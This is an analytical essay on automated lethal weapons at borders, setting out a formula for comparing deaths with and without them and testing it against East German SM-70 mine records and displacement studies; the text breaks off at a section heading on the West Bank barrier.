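# Automated lethal force at borders: deterrence and the risk of unintended killing

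## What automated border weapons are and how to compare deaths with and without them

Automated lethal force is potentially deadly force that a sensor or program triggers without a person deciding on that particular shot. English landowners rigged guns to tripwires against poachers until the law banned the practice in 1827. In the twentieth century, East Germany put tripwire mines on the fence that kept its citizens from leaving. South Korea has since stationed guns that can automatically spot and track a person in the demilitarized zone facing the North, and NATO is planning a largely uncrewed defensive zone opposite Russia and Belarus.

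No treaty yet deals specifically with the newer weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to the 163 states that had called for such negotiations a month earlier. Until an instrument exists, anyone reviewing a proposed border weapon has to judge it under general law and by its likely effect on human life. Judging that effect means comparing how many people would die with the weapon and how many would die without it.

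### Who decides on the shot

Official definitions of autonomous weapons depend on whether the weapon can fire without a person's involvement. The provisional wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the CCW's expert group, covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target. This matters at a border because an engineer may have programmed a gun to treat every human-shaped source of heat as hostile months before someone walks into range, so nobody chooses the particular person it targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition, which also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can select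 and engage targets without further input.

States have not agreed on what "selecting" a target means. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* recounts that the experts dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and put it back in December, without agreeing on what activity the words describe. A tripwire, for example, responds only to tension and holds no image of a person, so it is hard to say whether it selects a target. *'A moral red line'?*, by Rabechault and Zamora, quotes the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". The dispute hardly matters for counting deaths. Mines and robots belong in the same comparison because nobody decides when the mine explodes or the robot fires.

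Border weapons fall into five classes, according to who or what decides to fire. A victim-activated weapon is set off by the person it hits. The best-known border example is East Germany's SM-70, a fragmentation mine with a tripwire. In *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of sentry weapons, Brehm (2017) notes that official documents used words such as "Selbstschussanlagen" (self-firing installations), which encouraged the public to believe that automated sentry guns secured the border.

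A person aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance, so it is not automated lethal force. Israel's Sentry Tech, a row of machine-gun stations along the Gaza border, works this way. Sensors pick up a possible target, but the operator has to check it through the station's own optics and pull the trigger.

With a human in the loop, the machine detects and tracks targets, but a person must approve each shot. The South Korean firm DoDaam says its Super aEgis II turret can detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight and 2.2 kilometres away at night. The original version could fire by itself, but after customers raised concerns, DoDaam required a human operator to unlock the firing function. An assessor would want to know whether the operator must do this for every shot. If he unlocks the gun once at the start of a watch and it then fires at whatever it finds, he is at most supervising.

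A weapon with a human on the loop can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to several reports, the SGR-A1, another South Korean sentry robot, can operate this way, though its manufacturer has denied it (Velez-Green, 2015, *The South Korean Sentry*). A Department of Defense directive that the Pentagon replaced in 2023 allowed such supervised weapons to defend manned sites against sudden or massed attack, but not to select people as targets.

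Examples of weapons operating without supervision come from the battlefield. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times account of a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the area, and the onboard AI reportedly picked the object to hit. Such strikes still seem exceptional. Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия* reports that, as of August 2026, the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch had seen no weapon in routine service that went from detection to strike entirely by itself. Brehm found in 2017 that no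 deployed sentry gun was selecting and attacking targets without direct human intervention, so a claim that an unsupervised gun now guards a border would need newer evidence.

A weapon's class depends on how it is used as much as on its hardware. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The difference is a rule or a software setting, and either can change in an afternoon. DoDaam's engineers regarded the need for a human operator as "a temporary state". Reitinger observes in *Warfare* that the step from a human on the loop to no supervision is also a matter of degree, giving the example of a commander who simply switches a sentry gun on. A review should therefore record what the weapon can do, what its rules of use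 allow, and who has the authority to change those rules.

### Intended, wrongful and unintended killing

Some of the deaths a border weapon causes are both intended and lawful. A clear example is the death of an attacking soldier who is still fighting when he reaches a defended line in wartime.

Other deaths are intended but wrongful. Refugees died on the inner German border because the state had ordered that they not get across alive. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights considered the mines there together with the guards' orders to "annihilate border violators", and held that the practice flagrantly infringed basic rights. Brehm explains the court's reasoning. Lethal force must be absolutely necessary for a legitimate purpose, and these killings did not protect anyone from violence, serve a lawful arrest or put down a riot. The former head of the border troops had defended the mines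 before a UN committee with arguments that could also be used to sell a sentry robot: the mines lay only in military exclusion zones, high fences kept people from straying in, signs gave warning, and everyone knew the danger. Even if all of that were true and the devices worked exactly as designed, the killings would still be wrongful.

Unintended killing is the killing of someone the operators would not have chosen to kill had they known the facts. A case from Turkey shows how this can happen, although the victim survived. Security forces had mined part of a village's grazing land around their station. They fenced the area, put up signs and told the villagers. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the state had not meant to endanger him but still found a violation of his right to life, because the precautions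 were "clearly insufficient" to keep children out.

Electronic weapons have many more ways of going wrong. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy listed causes of "unintended engagements" that include, according to FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), human error, malfunction, faulty code, jamming, decoys, cyber attack and unforeseen situations. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, told WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that autonomous weapons may fail to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender.

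Whether a killing is unintended depends on the operators' orders. If the same gun shoots a refugee at two different borders, the death is unintended where the commanders wanted to stop only soldiers, but intended and wrongful where they wanted nobody to pass. An error rate counts only the unintended death. A manufacturer may truthfully report that its gun mistakes a deer for a man once in ten thousand detections, but that figure doesn't cover the men it correctly detects and should not shoot. By that measure, the East German mines could have had no errors and still killed people wrongfully. A count of deaths has to include everyone the weapon kills, whether or not the specification lists the death as a fault.

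### What each side claims

Supporters argue that a certain and tireless defence saves lives because fewer people challenge it. Velez-Green reasons that leaders start wars when they expect to win, and that an automated sentry, which is not subject to fatigue or panic, deters attack by lowering that expectation. He argues that these weapons kill very few innocent people where civilians stay out of the zone.

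Critics say that automated weapons kill people whom a human would have spared. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that such a weapon cannot detect the subtle cues an officer uses to recognise that somebody is not a threat, cannot weigh whether force is proportionate, and cannot talk a person down so that shooting remains a last resort. Another objection is that the weapon endangers people who never come near it by pushing them onto a more dangerous route.

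The two cases are mostly about different borders. Velez-Green is writing about a fortified front between two armies. He says such a weapon "would surely do more harm than good" on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are no military threat. Human Rights Watch writes largely about policing. Anyone proposing such a weapon for a particular place has to show which of these borders it would be guarding.

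Both claims also depend on how people respond. Deterrence means that people do not attempt a crossing or an attack because they expect it to fail or to bring them too much harm. Denial means physically stopping those who try. Expecting to be stopped can also deter people, which is the mechanism in Velez-Green's argument. Displacement means that crossings or attacks shift to another place, time or method. Deterrence and displacement could equally explain a fall in attempts at the guarded stretch, so the fall alone cannot show that anybody is safer.

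### Adding up the deaths

One line of arithmetic holds the competing effects together:

deaths = N×q + R×s + T + E

N is the number of attempts to cross the guarded stretch in a year, and q is the chance that an attempt ends in death. R is the number of people who switch to another route because of the defence, and s is the death rate on that route. T is the number of deaths caused by attackers who get through. E is the number of deaths among people who were not crossing, such as a shepherd, a repair crew or a guard at his post. An assessor calculates Nq + Rs + T + E twice, once for the weapon and once for whatever would guard the border otherwise, and compares the totals.

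The value of q is the share of attempts that end in death. It differs from the gun's accuracy because people who turn back at a warning or whom guards arrest also count as attempts without a death. N counts attempts while R counts people, so a man whom guards turn back four times adds four to N, but only one to R if he then goes by sea.

Suppose human guards face 1,000 attempts a year and one attempt in a hundred ends in death (q = 0.01), which gives 10 deaths. An automated line then replaces the guards, and one attempt in five is fatal (q = 0.2). With the other terms at zero, deaths stay at 10 only if attempts fall to 50, because 50 × 0.2 = 10. Attempts must fall to a twentieth of their previous number because each one is twenty times as deadly.

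If 300 people switch to a sea route on which three in a hundred die (s = 0.03), nine of them drown. One death at the line then makes the total equal to the number who would die without the weapons, so the break-even point drops to 5 attempts a year.

Deaths from attacks also change the result. Suppose that raiders get past the guards and kill 5 people a year, and that the automated line would prevent all of those deaths. The total under the guards is then 15. The automated line still has 9 deaths at sea, so it can cause 6 at the border before its total also reaches 15, which corresponds to 30 attempts. Preventing the raids helps a good deal, but the weapon must still deter 97 per cent of the people who used to try to cross.

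The general rule follows from rearranging the formula:

break-even N = (total deaths under the alternative − R×s − T − E) ÷ q

Every value on the right except the first total belongs to the automated line. The rule shows which uncertainties matter. In the example, each shepherd the line kills in a year lowers the break-even point by 5 attempts, since 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. If 500 people go by sea instead of 300, 15 drown, and there are at least as many deaths with the line as with the guards, even if nobody approaches it. If q is 0.1 rather than 0.2, the break-even point doubles to 60. But q and N are probably linked. A gun that warns, waits and holds its fire kills a smaller share of the people who try to cross, but it may also deter fewer people from trying. A proposal overstates the benefit if it assumes this gun's low death rate but the deterrent effect of one that fires without restraint.

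The formula also omits deaths among people who stay where they are. If each attempt in the example is one person, then at 30 attempts and 300 sea crossings, another 670 people have stayed. Counting no deaths among them is reasonable if they wanted better wages, but badly wrong if they were fleeing a massacre. An assessor with evidence of what happens to those who stay should add their deaths to the total.

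### Whose deaths, over what period, against which alternative

Whether an attacker's death counts as much as a refugee's is a moral choice that arithmetic cannot settle, but it can change which defence looks better. Take the example at its last break-even point, with 15 deaths under either defence. Suppose that 3 of the 6 people the automated line kills at the border are armed raiders, while all 10 whom the guards killed were unarmed. An assessor who counts everyone equally would rate the two defences the same, but one who excludes attackers would prefer the automated line, with 12 deaths against 15.

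The comparison should also include guards' deaths. If two guards a year died at their posts, total deaths under the human defence would be 17, and the two defences would result in equal deaths at 40 attempts instead of 30. Keeping soldiers out of danger is one of the better arguments for automation, so omitting their deaths biases the comparison against it. Published comparisons should list deaths by group so that readers can apply their own weights. A low total does not make a wrongful killing lawful, whatever weights are used.

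The comparison depends on the period it covers, because people take time to learn about a weapon. Suppose, again with invented figures and leaving out the sea and the raids, that 200 people try to cross the new line in its first year and 20 in each year after that. The line kills 40 people in the first year and 4 in each later year, while guards would have killed 10 every year. After five years the line has killed 56 people, compared with 50 for the guards. Both totals are 60 after six years, and after ten years the line has killed 76 people, compared with 100 for the guards. Reviewers who looked only at the first year would therefore reject a weapon that leads to fewer deaths over the decade, provided that the deterrence lasts.

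When attacks are rare, a few years without one is weak evidence that border weapons deter them. An average of 5 deaths a year from attacks might reflect a 5 per cent chance each year of one attack that kills 100. There would then be roughly a 77 per cent chance of no attack over five years, even if the weapons had no effect. A comparison can also miss deaths that occur after the period it covers, since uncleared mines can go on killing people long after the dispute that justified them has ended.

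The choice of alternative can reverse the conclusion. In the invented figures below, there are still 100 attempts a year at the automated line, and E is zero throughout.

| Defence | Deaths at the guarded stretch | Deaths on other routes | Deaths from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Armed guards | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Unarmed sensors with patrols | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
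| Guns with a remote operator | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Automated line | 20 | 9 | 0 | 29 |

The automated line results in 11 fewer deaths a year than an open border, but 14 more than the armed guards who would otherwise stand there, 12 more than remote-controlled guns and 20 more than sensors with patrols. Guards already prevent 35 of the 40 deaths from attacks, so the automated line can prevent only 5 more, while a comparison with no defence counts all 40 as its benefit. The line should be compared with whatever the state would otherwise do with the same money and the same time to prepare. Occasionally that is close to nothing, for instance when an army cannot find enough soldiers to hold a long frontier, but whoever proposes the weapon should have to prove it.

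Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing the weapon with a guard who never panics or obeys a criminal order. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police violate human rights, "sometimes egregiously", and the East German guards who shot refugees were humans following orders. The comparison should be with the guards the state actually employs, acting under the orders it gives them.

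Velez-Green makes a more careful comparison than the table's first row, because he considers soldiers alone, a robot with a human in the loop and a robot with a human on the loop. By his account, most of the robot's benefits don't depend on automated fire. Sensors that do not tire would "drastically improve" monitoring and reaction even if a person had to approve every shot. Letting the robot fire without approval has a narrower benefit. It helps when waves of attackers, or intrusions at several points at once, overwhelm the operators, and when a sniper might escape in the split second that approval takes. He gives no figures for how often either would happen. On a border where massed assaults are unlikely, a remote operator or a human in the loop would provide nearly all of the benefit, so automated fire would add very little to justify the extra deaths it caused.

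## Estimating deterrence from the record of the inner German border

People whom a weapon deters never appear at the border, so an assessor has to infer their number from those who do. East Germany left an unusually full record. Its army and secret police both counted the people who tried to cross the border with West Germany, and researchers gained access to their files after the Wall fell. The border ran about 1,400 kilometres from the Baltic to Czechoslovakia, and part of the fence carried SM-70 tripwire mines from 1970 to 1984.

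### Attempts, successes and a comparison

Estimating deterrence requires knowing how many people tried to cross, including those the police arrested long before they reached the fence, because the number who succeeded can't separate deterrence from denial. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to cross and 100 succeed, and that only 20 succeed once a weapon is in place. The weapon may have deterred 800 people from trying, with one in ten of the rest still getting through. Or it may have deterred nobody and stopped 80 more people at the fence, which is denial. In that case, 1,000 people a year would still risk being killed by the weapon.

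Attempts also fall for reasons unrelated to the weapon, such as the state starting to issue passports. Figures from before the weapon arrived show any trend that was already under way. Comparison with an unarmed stretch of the same border helps to show what else changed in the same years, but it misleads if people try the unarmed stretch instead. Each person who does so lowers one count and raises the other, so the gap between them grows by two even though that person was not deterred.

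How the weapon deters also matters. Criminologists distinguish the certainty of being caught from the severity of the penalty. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence, found much more consistent support for the deterrent effect of certainty than for that of severity. Making the penalty harsher adds little deterrence.

Simple arithmetic gives one reason. Let B be what a person gains by getting across, C the penalty for failing and p his chance of failing. The attempt is worth (1 − p)B − pC to him. If B and C are both 100 and p is 0.5, it is worth nothing and he is undecided. Raising the penalty by a fifth, to 120, makes the attempt worth −10. Raising the chance of failure by a fifth, to 0.6, makes it worth −20, because he is both less likely to gain B and more likely to suffer the penalty. On this reasoning, a weapon that maims people whom guards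 would have caught anyway should deter less than one that stops people who would have got through. However, Nagin's evidence comes from ordinary crime, and sudden death may frighten people in a way that a longer prison sentence does not.

### The SM-70

East Germany began mounting SM-70 fragmentation mines on the border fence in 1970 and eventually had about 60,000 of them along 440 kilometres, mostly rural stretches where escapes had been common. Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, a page from the archive of East Germany's secret police, describes the device as a funnel filled with explosive and metal fragments. It pointed into East German territory and went off when the tension changed in the wires along the fence. East Germany never used it on the Berlin Wall.

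Birds settling on the wires fired the early devices so often that border troops strung an inert "bird wire" above them as a perch. This helped only a little. Deer, high winds, snow, ice, falling branches and brambles kept setting off the mines, as did West Germans who threw stones at them. A count of detonations would therefore be a very poor measure of the number of people at the fence.

The devices also injured people who were not trying to escape. Seewald's *Das Grenzregime der DDR auf der internationalen Bühne im Jahre 1976* reproduces a West German list of border incidents since late 1972. In April 1973 a drunken man from Lübbow tried to climb the fence from the western side and was hospitalized with fragment wounds from his shins to his head. In February 1976 a woman from Kassel lost her right leg after she and her husband strayed or walked across the border. The list also includes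 15 mine accidents among East German troops, which injured 17 men. Many happened while soldiers were searching for mines or clearing them. Hertle and Sälter's *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* gives a total for all years of 253 people injured by mines, 101 of them border soldiers.

People feared the device regardless of how it worked. Even Western intelligence agencies shared the public's mistaken belief that it was a robot gun. East Germany denied that the device existed, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*. The West knew little about its construction until Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner, took one off the fence in March 1976 to prove that it was real. A Stasi squad shot him dead when he came back for another. The rumour of a robot gun probably kept some people away, though nobody knows how many. A modern weapon's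 reputation may likewise deter more or fewer people than its performance would justify.

### The army's count of 1974 to 1979

At the end of the 1970s, the East German army reviewed attempts to cross the inner German border from January 1974 to November 1979 and counted 4,956 people. The police arrested 3,984 of them in the outer restricted zone, which was five kilometres deep. Border troops and their devices stopped another 743 closer to the border, and 229 got across.

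The 743 almost certainly includes the 205 people caught at the signal fence, 48 stopped by mines, 43 stopped by SM-70s and 67 caught at the border fence itself, although published summaries of the study list these groups as additional. Counting them separately would bring the total to 5,319, which is 363 more than the number of attempts, and the four groups add up to exactly 363. That leaves 380 people whom guards arrested between the two fences. The breakdown of the 229 people who got across adds up to 230, with 129 coming through unmined sectors, 89 through minefields and 12 past SM-70s.

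The SM-70 stopped 43 of the 55 people who are known to have reached it, or 78 per cent. Buried mines stopped 48 of 137, or 35 per cent. These rates measure only how often the last obstacle stopped people, so they exclude anyone whom guards caught earlier. A detonation did not always stop a person. The West German list includes two refugees who reached the West in 1973 with fragments in their bodies.

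An assessor should not use 0.78 as the death rate q, because "stopped" means killed or injured. Prosecutors attributed 33 deaths to mines and SM-70s over the border's entire existence, and 152 civilians survived with injuries. If all of the dead were civilians, about 18 per cent of civilian casualties died.

The devices accounted for only 91 of 4,727 stops, or 2 per cent. Police in the outer zone made 84 per cent, catching four in five of all the people who tried to escape. If there had been no SM-70s and all 43 of the people they stopped had escaped, 272 people would have got across instead of 229, and the chance of failing would have been 94.5 per cent instead of 95.4. Even among the 972 people who got past the police, the share who failed would have fallen only from 76 to 72 per cent.

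If Nagin's finding holds for borders, such a small difference in certainty should have deterred few people. Any large effect must have come from people fearing being maimed or overestimating the odds. But the calculation assumes that the same 4,956 people would have tried if the fence had been harmless, and more might have tried.

Comparing stretches of fence with and without SM-70s could test whether the devices deterred escapes. At their greatest extent they covered almost a third of the border, yet only 5 per cent of successful escapers came past them, and only 55 people in nearly six years are known to have reached them. Some people who would have crossed there may have stayed at home, while others may have headed for an unmined sector or been stopped by police before reaching the fence. These groups cannot be separated using the published figures, which omit the number of people who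 set out for each kind of stretch and the length of the unmined sectors. The army also installed SM-70s where escapes were most frequent, so the stretches already differed before installation.

### Before and after the devices

Direct escapes from East Germany to the West fell from 21,105 in 1962–70 to 7,816 in 1971–79 and 2,672 in 1980–88. The yearly figures in German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees and Escapees 1961 1990* do not fit the reading that the SM-70 caused this decline. Direct escapes fell by three quarters between 1963 and 1970, from 3,692 to 901, when the SM-70 had barely appeared. They then doubled to 1,842 in 1973, while troops were installing it, before falling again to 463 in 1979.

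Most of these direct escapes cannot have gone over the fence. The table lists 3,897 for 1974 to 1979, but the army counted only 229 people crossing the inner German border in almost exactly the same period. Unless the army missed a great many, the others went over the Berlin Wall, by sea, or through checkpoints, hidden in vehicles. On these figures, only about one direct escape in 17 crossed a border where mines or SM-70s could have stopped it, so the national total is a very imprecise measure of the devices' effect.

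Their removal provides a second test if nothing similar replaced them. According to some accounts, troops laid extra buried mines, which stayed in the ground until 1990. *Macht und Ohnmacht der Todesgrenze* (Schultke, 2000) instead reports that the SM-70s had gone by 1984 and that troops had cleared all the buried mines by 1985, with a signal fence and more dog runs taking their place. Hertle and Sälter also date the mines to 1961–1985. Since these two accounts agree, it is reasonable to treat 1986 to 1988 as years without automated lethal force.

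The table below compares the number of people who left each year with the Stasi's count of attempts by all routes, successful or not. The bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, has published a simplified version of the Stasi count for 1976 to 1985.

| Year | Direct escapes | Escapes through other countries | Official exit permits | Attempts by all routes (Stasi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
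| 1980 | 424 | 2,552 | 8,775 | 4,193 |
| 1981 | 298 | 2,599 | 11,093 | 3,575 |
| 1982 | 283 | 2,282 | 9,113 | 3,724 |
| 1983 | 228 | 2,259 | 7,729 | 3,607 |
| 1984 | 192 | 3,459 | 34,982 | 2,595 |
| 1985 | 160 | 3,324 | 18,752 | 2,136 |
| 1986 | 210 | 4,450 | 19,982 | no figure |
| 1987 | 288 | 5,964 | 11,459 | no figure |
| 1988 | 590 | 9,115 | 29,033 | no figure |

Attempts fell by 41 per cent between 1983 and 1985, as the government removed the SM-70s, and direct escapes fell too. If the devices had been deterring large numbers of people, both should have risen. But in 1984 the government also let 34,982 people leave legally, more than four times as many as the year before. Staadt's *Die DDR zuletzt* quotes a study by two Stasi students that describes this as a special measure for persistent or hostile applicants. Many of the people most likely to try the fence had therefore already left,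 so attempts could have fallen even if removing the devices weakened deterrence.

Direct escapes did rise later, from 160 in 1985 to 590 in 1988, or 3.7 times. Escapes through other countries rose 2.7 times in the same period, although removing the SM-70s had not made those routes easier. If direct escapes had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 440 in 1988, so the removal of the devices might explain the other 150. I would not rely on that figure, because escapes through other countries are a poor control. The Stasi recorded 6,061 successful escapes from January to November 1988, and in 5,454 of them people had failed to return from approved trips to the West. The wish to leave was also growing. By April 1988 about 112,000 people had applied to emigrate, compared with 78,000 in 1986.

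Guards still stopped most people without the devices. The defence minister, Heinz Keßler, reported to the party leader, Erich Honecker, that 93 per cent of 2,337 attempts had failed in 1988, close to the 95 per cent in the army's earlier study. Keßler's figures cover more than the inner German border, and Staadt considers them incomplete, but the Stasi's figures also show that most attempts failed. Excluding people who overstayed trips or crossed the borders of other socialist states, at most 304 of the successful escapers in those eleven months went over East Germany's own borders. The Stasi counted 2,183 people whom the authorities had stopped on those borders, so at least 88 per cent of attempts there failed.

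Guarding the border took many soldiers. Schultke calculates that 38,000 stood along the frontier in 1987, when there were 454 arrests in the border area. But the SM-70s had not saved any manpower, since by his account the border troops had numbered about 50,000 from the late 1950s until the Wall fell. Estimating the devices' deterrent effect therefore means comparing guards who had them with the same number of guards who did not.

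### Where else people went

Escapes through other countries fell from 56,970 in 1962–70 to 27,576 in 1971–79. If the fence had only redirected people, they should have risen as direct escapes fell. Legal departures did not make up the difference either, since official exit permits dropped from 146,129 to 85,434. This suggests that the closed border as a whole kept people at home, but it does not isolate the effect of the SM-70. Escapes through other countries recovered to 36,152 in 1980–88, but the rise came while the SM-70s were being removed or after they were gone. From 1980 to 1983, when the devices were at or near their full number, these escapes averaged about 2,400 a year, compared with 3,100 in the 1970s.

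Counts of successful escapes can miss displacement, though, if people who changed route were caught on the new one. The Ministry for State Security (MfS, or Stasi) recorded 138 people for acts against the Hungarian border in 1977 and 186 in 1978. Their share of its cases rose from 18 to 29 per cent, which implies that the total fell from about 770 to 640. Many of the accused had chosen Hungary because they expected its borders with Austria and Yugoslavia to be lightly guarded, without special installations like those on the border with West Germany. Their reasons for choosing this route are direct evidence of displacement. Many people had already planned to leave through another socialist state in earlier years, including 54 per cent of those the MfS investigated in 1975 and 56 per cent in 1976.

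Some people changed their method instead. After two families floated to the West in a home-made balloon in September 1979, the Stasi noted a growing interest in such craft. According to a report held by the Stasi Mediathek, the authorities prevented 72 planned escapes by balloon or other aircraft and arrested 151 people.

In 2023 the Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang", a joint project of three German universities, published the results of its search for victims, *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten*. The researchers examined 656 drownings in the Baltic between 1961 and 1989 and verified 135 as failed escapes. They firmly suspected an escape in 13 more cases and found signs of one, but no proof, in another 105. According to one press estimate, more than 5,600 people tried to escape by sea. On that figure, between 2.4 per cent (verified cases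 only) and 4.5 per cent (all three groups) of them drowned, which gives a rough value for s, the death rate on the alternative route.

The SM-70 does not explain all of these drownings. Nearly a fifth of the verified cases happened in 1961 and 1962, just after the Wall closed the easy route out through Berlin and years before the first device was installed. Those deaths resulted from sealing the country. The same researchers found 58 people who died trying to escape through other Eastern Bloc states. Together with the verified drownings, they make up 193 of the 429 known deaths in escape attempts, or 45 per cent. A count limited to the 133 deaths on the inner German border would exclude all 193.

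### Deaths from devices and deaths from gunfire

Berlin prosecutors, who collected evidence for the trials of border guards and their leaders, could prove 270 violent deaths at East Germany's borders between 1949 and 1989. Border forces shot 237 of these people or killed them by other violence, and mines or SM-70s killed 33. All 33 deaths from these devices occurred on the inner German border after August 1961, where guards killed 50 people in the same period. The devices therefore caused 40 per cent of the proven violent deaths on that border after August 1961. Their share of all 270 deaths is smaller because that total also includes deaths in Berlin and deaths before August 1961.

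In the army's study, mines and SM-70s accounted for only 2 per cent of the stops. That study covers six years and the prosecutors' figures cover 28, so the two can't be combined to give an exact death rate, but the gap is probably too wide to be explained by the difference in dates. Mines and SM-70s killed far more often per person stopped than the police and guards did, mainly because the police and guards arrested most of the people they stopped, but also because some guards avoided shooting.

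Published death tolls range from 197 to 1,135 because, as Hertle and Sälter explain, each organization counted something different. The lowest figure comes from a West German office in Salzgitter that had no access to East German files. Prosecutors counted 270, leaving out accidents and anything they could not prove. A special police unit reached 421 because it included suspected cases. The highest figure, from the Berlin association Arbeitsgemeinschaft 13. August, includes guards who killed themselves, unidentified bodies from border rivers, and abducted Westerners whom the authorities executed. In 1995, the association claimed 825 deaths, of which 258 had no individual evidence. Hertle and Sälter removed the categories with no clear link to the border, which left about 780 deaths, and they still considered that too high.

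The later university research counted 919 deaths and grouped them by circumstance, which makes it more useful for the formula. An assessor estimating q would start from the 133 people who died trying to cross the inner German border. E, the deaths among people who were not crossing, would include 57 people there who had no intention of escaping, five soldiers whom mines killed by accident, and many of the 199 guards on that border who died in other accidents, more than half of which involved firearms. A fair comparison of mines with armed guards would count the accidental deaths from both.

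### A border that faced inwards

East Germany could make escape so unlikely because it controlled the country behind the fence. The police knew who lived in the border villages, informers reported people's plans, and between 1960 and 1988 courts passed more than 71,000 prison sentences for trying to leave. The record is good evidence that such a state can keep most of its people in with very few automatic weapons. It is much weaker evidence about a border meant to keep people out, because a state cannot post its police in the enemy's villages. With no police to catch people before they reach the fence, a device there might raise their chance of failure much more than the SM-70 did. That would favour automation if the device worked and stopped only the people it should.

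The benefits would also differ. Refugees who reached West Germany posed no threat to anyone there, so T, the deaths caused by attackers who get through, was zero with or without the SM-70. The device could save lives only by discouraging journeys on which people might die, and East Germany could do that more safely by letting people leave legally. Between 1961 and 1988 it gave 382,481 people permission to leave, more than nine times the number who escaped directly. Officials complained that each departure encouraged relatives and neighbours to apply, but applying did not put anyone's life at risk.

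The 4,956 people in the army's study were trying to leave their own country, so their success rate cannot be used to predict whether a row of sentry guns would deter a hostile government. An army or an armed band weighs the risks differently from a family that wants to live elsewhere, because its commanders can send men who have no say, accept losses, and try again with better equipment.

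## Estimating where attackers and migrants go instead

Someone who gives up on a guarded stretch of border may stay home, cross somewhere else, wait for a better time or try a method the guards did not plan for. Researchers have looked for such shifts around modern walls and fences, many of them in Israel and on the US-Mexico border. Their results help an assessor estimate R (the number of people who switch to another route) and T (the number of deaths caused by attackers who get through) in the formula.

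### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Each kind of displacement shows up differently in the records. When crossings move to another place, counts rise there soon after the first stretch closes. When people wait, daily counts dip and then jump, though annual totals may hardly change. A change of method appears only in records that distinguish between methods, such as bombs and knives. Attackers can also change targets, for instance by striking on their own side of the barrier, and a count of crossings would not include those attacks.

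A new measure can also reduce crime in nearby areas it does not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. They usually explain this by saying that offenders know about the measure but not how far it reaches, so they avoid more places than they need to. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 102 crime-prevention studies that found no displacement in 68 of them and some diffusion in 39. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary crime, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone goes around an obstacle.

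A study that counts attacks only along the guarded stretch of border will overstate the benefit of a weapon that displaces attacks and understate the benefit of one that also protects nearby areas. Both effects change the number of attacks there, so the places used for comparison need to be too far away to be affected.

Airline hijacking shows how to check whether attackers have switched methods. Airports began screening passengers and baggage in the early 1970s. According to figures Clarke gives in *Policing Terrorism*, hijackings of American airliners fell from about 30 a year in 1969–70 to 9 a year in 1973–85. If hijackers had switched to bombs, bombings of airliners should have increased, but worldwide they fell from 4.5 a year to 2.2. The economists Enders and Sandler argued that terrorists had moved to other kinds of attack in other countries. Clarke, who also worked on the study by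 Perry and colleagues, disputes this, arguing that different groups have different skills and aims.

### Stolen cars in Israel

Car theft provides the clearest measurement of geographic displacement. *Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers* (Getmansky, Grossman and Wright, 2019) studied the barrier that Israel began building between itself and the West Bank in 2002. Thieves took about 80 per cent of stolen cars into the West Bank, where workshops stripped them for parts. Israel built the northern section first because most suicide bombers were coming from the north. Car theft played no part in that decision, so the researchers could compare northern towns with southern ones that had no barrier yet. They also included a third group of towns too far from the West Bank for the barrier to matter.

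| Towns | Monthly thefts per 1,000 residents before June 2002 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Northern, with the barrier | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| Southern, without it | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Distant | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Thefts in the north fell by almost half. Comparing the north with the south exaggerates the barrier's benefit, because it counts the increase in the south in the barrier's favour. After adjusting for differences between the towns, the estimated gap between north and south was 0.671 thefts. Relative to the distant towns, thefts fell by 0.415 in the north and rose by 0.256 in the south, which together account for the gap. So nearly two-fifths of the apparent benefit was extra theft in the south. Across all the towns, the average rate fell only from 0.73 to 0.67.

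The thieves probably stayed where they were. Arrest records suggest that gangs already working in the south stole more cars, while northern gangs turned to other crimes such as burglary. Tracking known offenders would therefore have missed the displacement. Car theft also shifted easily because garages still wanted spare parts and any gang could supply them. Bombings differ because an organization that plans one has no competitor waiting to take over its business.

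### Attacks around the West Bank barrier

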